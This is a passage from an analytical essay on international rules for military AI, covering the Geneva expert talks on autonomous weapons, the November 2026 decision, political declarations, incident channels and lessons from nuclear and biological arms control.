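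An equivalent rule for AI might prohibit certain military purposes regardless of which model an army uses. But although nearly every government has renounced killing people with poison, none of the leading military powers has renounced using AI to find targets. A treaty that allowed AI for "permitted purposes" would therefore allow most of what armies already do.

The test of types and quantities has no obvious equivalent for AI either. An inspector who finds 50 tonnes of a chemical at a plant that needs one tonne a year has good reason to ask questions. But the same general-purpose model can summarise hospital records or rank targets, and an army can copy it in minutes while leaving the civilian version in place.

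The criterion's most serious limitation is that it depends on intent. It covers new ways of doing something that states have already agreed to forbid, but many emerging risks of military AI are accidents. No government intends its AI agents to copy one another's shortcuts or its AI advisers to make a crisis more violent. The criterion is much better suited to a rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, because the forbidden purpose is narrow and the rule would apply to every later model.

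Government experts in Geneva considered defining autonomous weapons by their purpose and rejected the idea. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group's definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Under such a definition, a drone that can select and attack targets alone would count as an autonomous weapon even if its manufacturer marketed it as operator-supervised. The drawback is that an update can suddenly bring a system under the definition by giving it a new ability.

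A language model on its own would fall outside the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the group of governmental experts (GGE) on LAWS. That definition requires a weapon and other components that work together as one system.

### Human judgement as a duty

A duty of conduct can protect people from a hazard that nobody has listed. Fujimoto and Benz recount how a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov did not need to know about that fault to doubt the warning, although one success does not show how often an officer in his position would be right.

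The experts' draft of December 2025 included several duties of this kind. States should keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and make sure they can switch a weapon off in time. They should test the weapon in realistic simulations and take steps against automation bias. The draft also prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

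The group weakened the draft before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, session transcript, 2026).

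The most important omission for emerging risks concerns modified systems. The 2025 draft called for a legal review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after the report, shows that France and the United States both considered work on this subject unfinished. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. States have therefore not yet agreed on an international equivalent of a review trigger.

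States can agree on wording and still disagree about what it means. Türkiye accepted "control and human judgement" on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Austria presumably hopes the phrase will require more.

### The Geneva decision of 21 November

The CCW's 128 members then had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. Members will not decide whether to make it binding until the experts finish drafting it.

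The main positions rest on different views of what is missing:

| Government | What it wanted | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiation of a binding protocol | More discussion would not settle the open questions, and separate national interpretations could undermine the law |
| Russia | More discussion within the CCW | Existing law already applies fully, and autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war |
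| United States | Voluntary norms and detailed technical work | States still need to work out how existing law applies |
| India | More time for structured discussion | Technology is changing quickly, and rules should not stigmatise it or hold back research |
| China | Further rules within the CCW, on terms acceptable to everyone | It gave little detail at the preparatory meeting |

Most governments wanted a stronger outcome. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states in August ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 of the convention's members. By November, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. If each of the 128 members had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, and they decided independently, there would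 be a 72 percent chance of at least one objection.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have a text to develop, which is more than they had in 2023, and governments may accept stronger wording while the text might still end up voluntary. But a government that fears the text will become binding has an equally good reason to weaken it now.

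Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and finished quickly both times, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. In September, South Africa, India and South Korea warned against moving the subject to other forums, even though South Africa supports a negotiating mandate. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the states that build most of them could still put pressure on those states, but it would do little about accidents between their armies.

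### Broader texts with weaker commitments

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. Several political texts cover military AI in general, including tools that only give advice, but none is legally binding.

| Text | Support | Notable absences or opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
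| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China and Russia |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit, September 2024 | About 60 states | China |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 159 votes to 2 | Russia and North Korea voted against |
| Declaration, A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | The United States and China |

The United States led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will test military AI throughout its life, train its users against automation bias, and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. They also pledge to build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. These commitments would cover all three stages of the illustration, and an army could apply the safeguard against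 unintended behaviour without listing that behaviour beforehand.

But nobody checks whether the endorsing states do any of this. An earlier version, from February 2023, also committed states to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version they endorsed that November did not.

The summits on responsible military AI have lost support among the largest powers. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series to bring governments, companies and researchers together on uses of AI beyond weapons. Reuters reported that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign the text at the summit in A Coruña, Spain. If so, the low number of signatures is weak evidence of what governments think of its 20 principles, which include human responsibility, clear chains of command and thorough testing.

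The General Assembly's 2024 resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A resolution the next year arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. Russia objects partly because it regards the CCW, where it has a veto, as the best place to discuss autonomous weapons and considers talks elsewhere counterproductive. The Assembly has passed a separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the first, in 2023, but against the one in 2025.

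The resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, but it does not oblige anyone to change their behaviour. The vote is therefore better evidence that governments want to discuss military AI than that they agree on what to do about it.

### Notices, shared tests and incident channels

Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits on weapons. They are the easiest rules to write for an undefined risk, because states only have to agree on when to talk and what to tell each other.

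The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 followed a series of dangerous encounters between the two navies. Each side promised to keep its ships clear of the other's, signal its intentions, and not aim guns or missiles at the other in mock attacks. Officers from both navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong. The negotiators did not have to predict which new ship or aircraft would cause the next problem, because the navies could discuss it at the annual meeting.

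An army could notify a neighbour before it tests autonomous drones near their border, without revealing how the drones work. The notice has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket after informing Russia and other governments, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. Russia activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from the country.

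The United States and India suggested in September that states exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. Armies could go further and share test methods, such as planting errors to see whether analysts catch them, while keeping the scores secret. This would sometimes improve a rival's system, which is a drawback, but an army also has an interest in its rival's safety because it may be the victim when the rival's system fails. Fujimoto and Benz similarly suggest that states may do best to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control. Türkiye has already rejected any reading of the experts' report that would require states to share source code or training data, so governments would probably agree to share methods at most.

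**Incident channels.** The United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Donald Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI under human control. According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. In November 2024, both governments had published accounts of a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

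A channel is useful only if the other side has a reason to believe what comes through it. Suppose the stage C agent has caused a strike on a neighbour's border guards, and the neighbour thinks a mistake and a deliberate attack are equally likely. A government that had made a mistake would apologise 95 percent of the time, but one that had attacked on purpose might also do so 80 percent of the time, to delay retaliation. By Bayes' rule, the apology raises the probability of a mistake only to

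0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent

Now suppose the government also pulls its drones back from the border for a week. If 80 percent of governments that had made a mistake would do this, but only 10 percent of those that had attacked on purpose, the withdrawal alone raises the probability of a mistake from 50 percent to about 89 percent. The figures are invented, but the reasoning supports agreeing in advance on actions that would put an attacker at a disadvantage.

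An explanation would also help, but AI makes the channel less useful for giving one. Fujimoto and Benz write that states normally settle misunderstandings by discussing evidence until they agree on what happened. If engineers cannot explain why a model failed, or promise that it will not fail again, the neighbour has less reason to accept that the strike was an accident. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that governments should set up ways to communicate about such failures before they deploy autonomous weapons.

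### Nuclear arms control as a model

In their paper for AI researchers, Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as the main model for military AI for three reasons. Nuclear weapons pose a danger on a comparable scale, nuclear arms control provides the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could verify, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. Underlying these reasons, they argue that rivals can share interests. The United States and the Soviet Union competed throughout the Cold War, but both gained from removing weapons that made a crisis more dangerous.

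Verification made many of these agreements possible. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and inspectors could check that number against missiles and bombers.

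Inspectors have nothing similar to count in AI. An inspector who examined the stage C agent on Monday could not tell whether the army had installed another version on Tuesday. Even with full access to a model, researchers cannot yet show from its internal workings that it will behave safely. Fujimoto and Benz accept this. They also note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change during negotiations. They mention critics' objection that openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy.

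The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may therefore be a closer comparison. It bans a whole class of weapons, but decades of talks have not produced a formal system for verifying compliance. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between peaceful and military work. All three factors apply to AI, and Fujimoto and Benz expect software to be even harder to verify.

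They propose looking to computing power for something measurable, and would limit such controls to military systems. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that more computing power is closely linked to particular military risks, which they want researchers to test. One reason for doubt is that a classifier like the one at stage A needs little computing power. Another is that the large models used at stages B and C may have civilian origins. A fixed limit would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a limit agreed today would, in three years, allow a model as capable as one that now needs eight times the limit.

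The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences is a precedent for handling undefined risks. Both sides knew that new technology might replace the interceptors and radars named in the treaty, so they added a statement that they would discuss specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". The treaty also set up a permanent commission where they could hold these discussions.

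The arrangement did not prevent a dispute in 1985, when the Reagan administration argued that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defences using new technology. Many of the treaty's supporters, including some of its negotiators, disagreed. The statement required the sides to discuss new systems but was not clear enough about what they could do in the meantime.

Governments could agree to a clause on military AI that requires them to meet within 30 days if an AI system causes deaths across a border, or if a state gives one control over a new class of weapon. The use in question would be suspended until they had met. Governments would not have to define the possible faults in advance. The clause would work best after an accident, because a state can observe a strike on its own territory far more easily than a change inside a rival's software. Before an accident, it would depend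 largely on states being honest about such changes.
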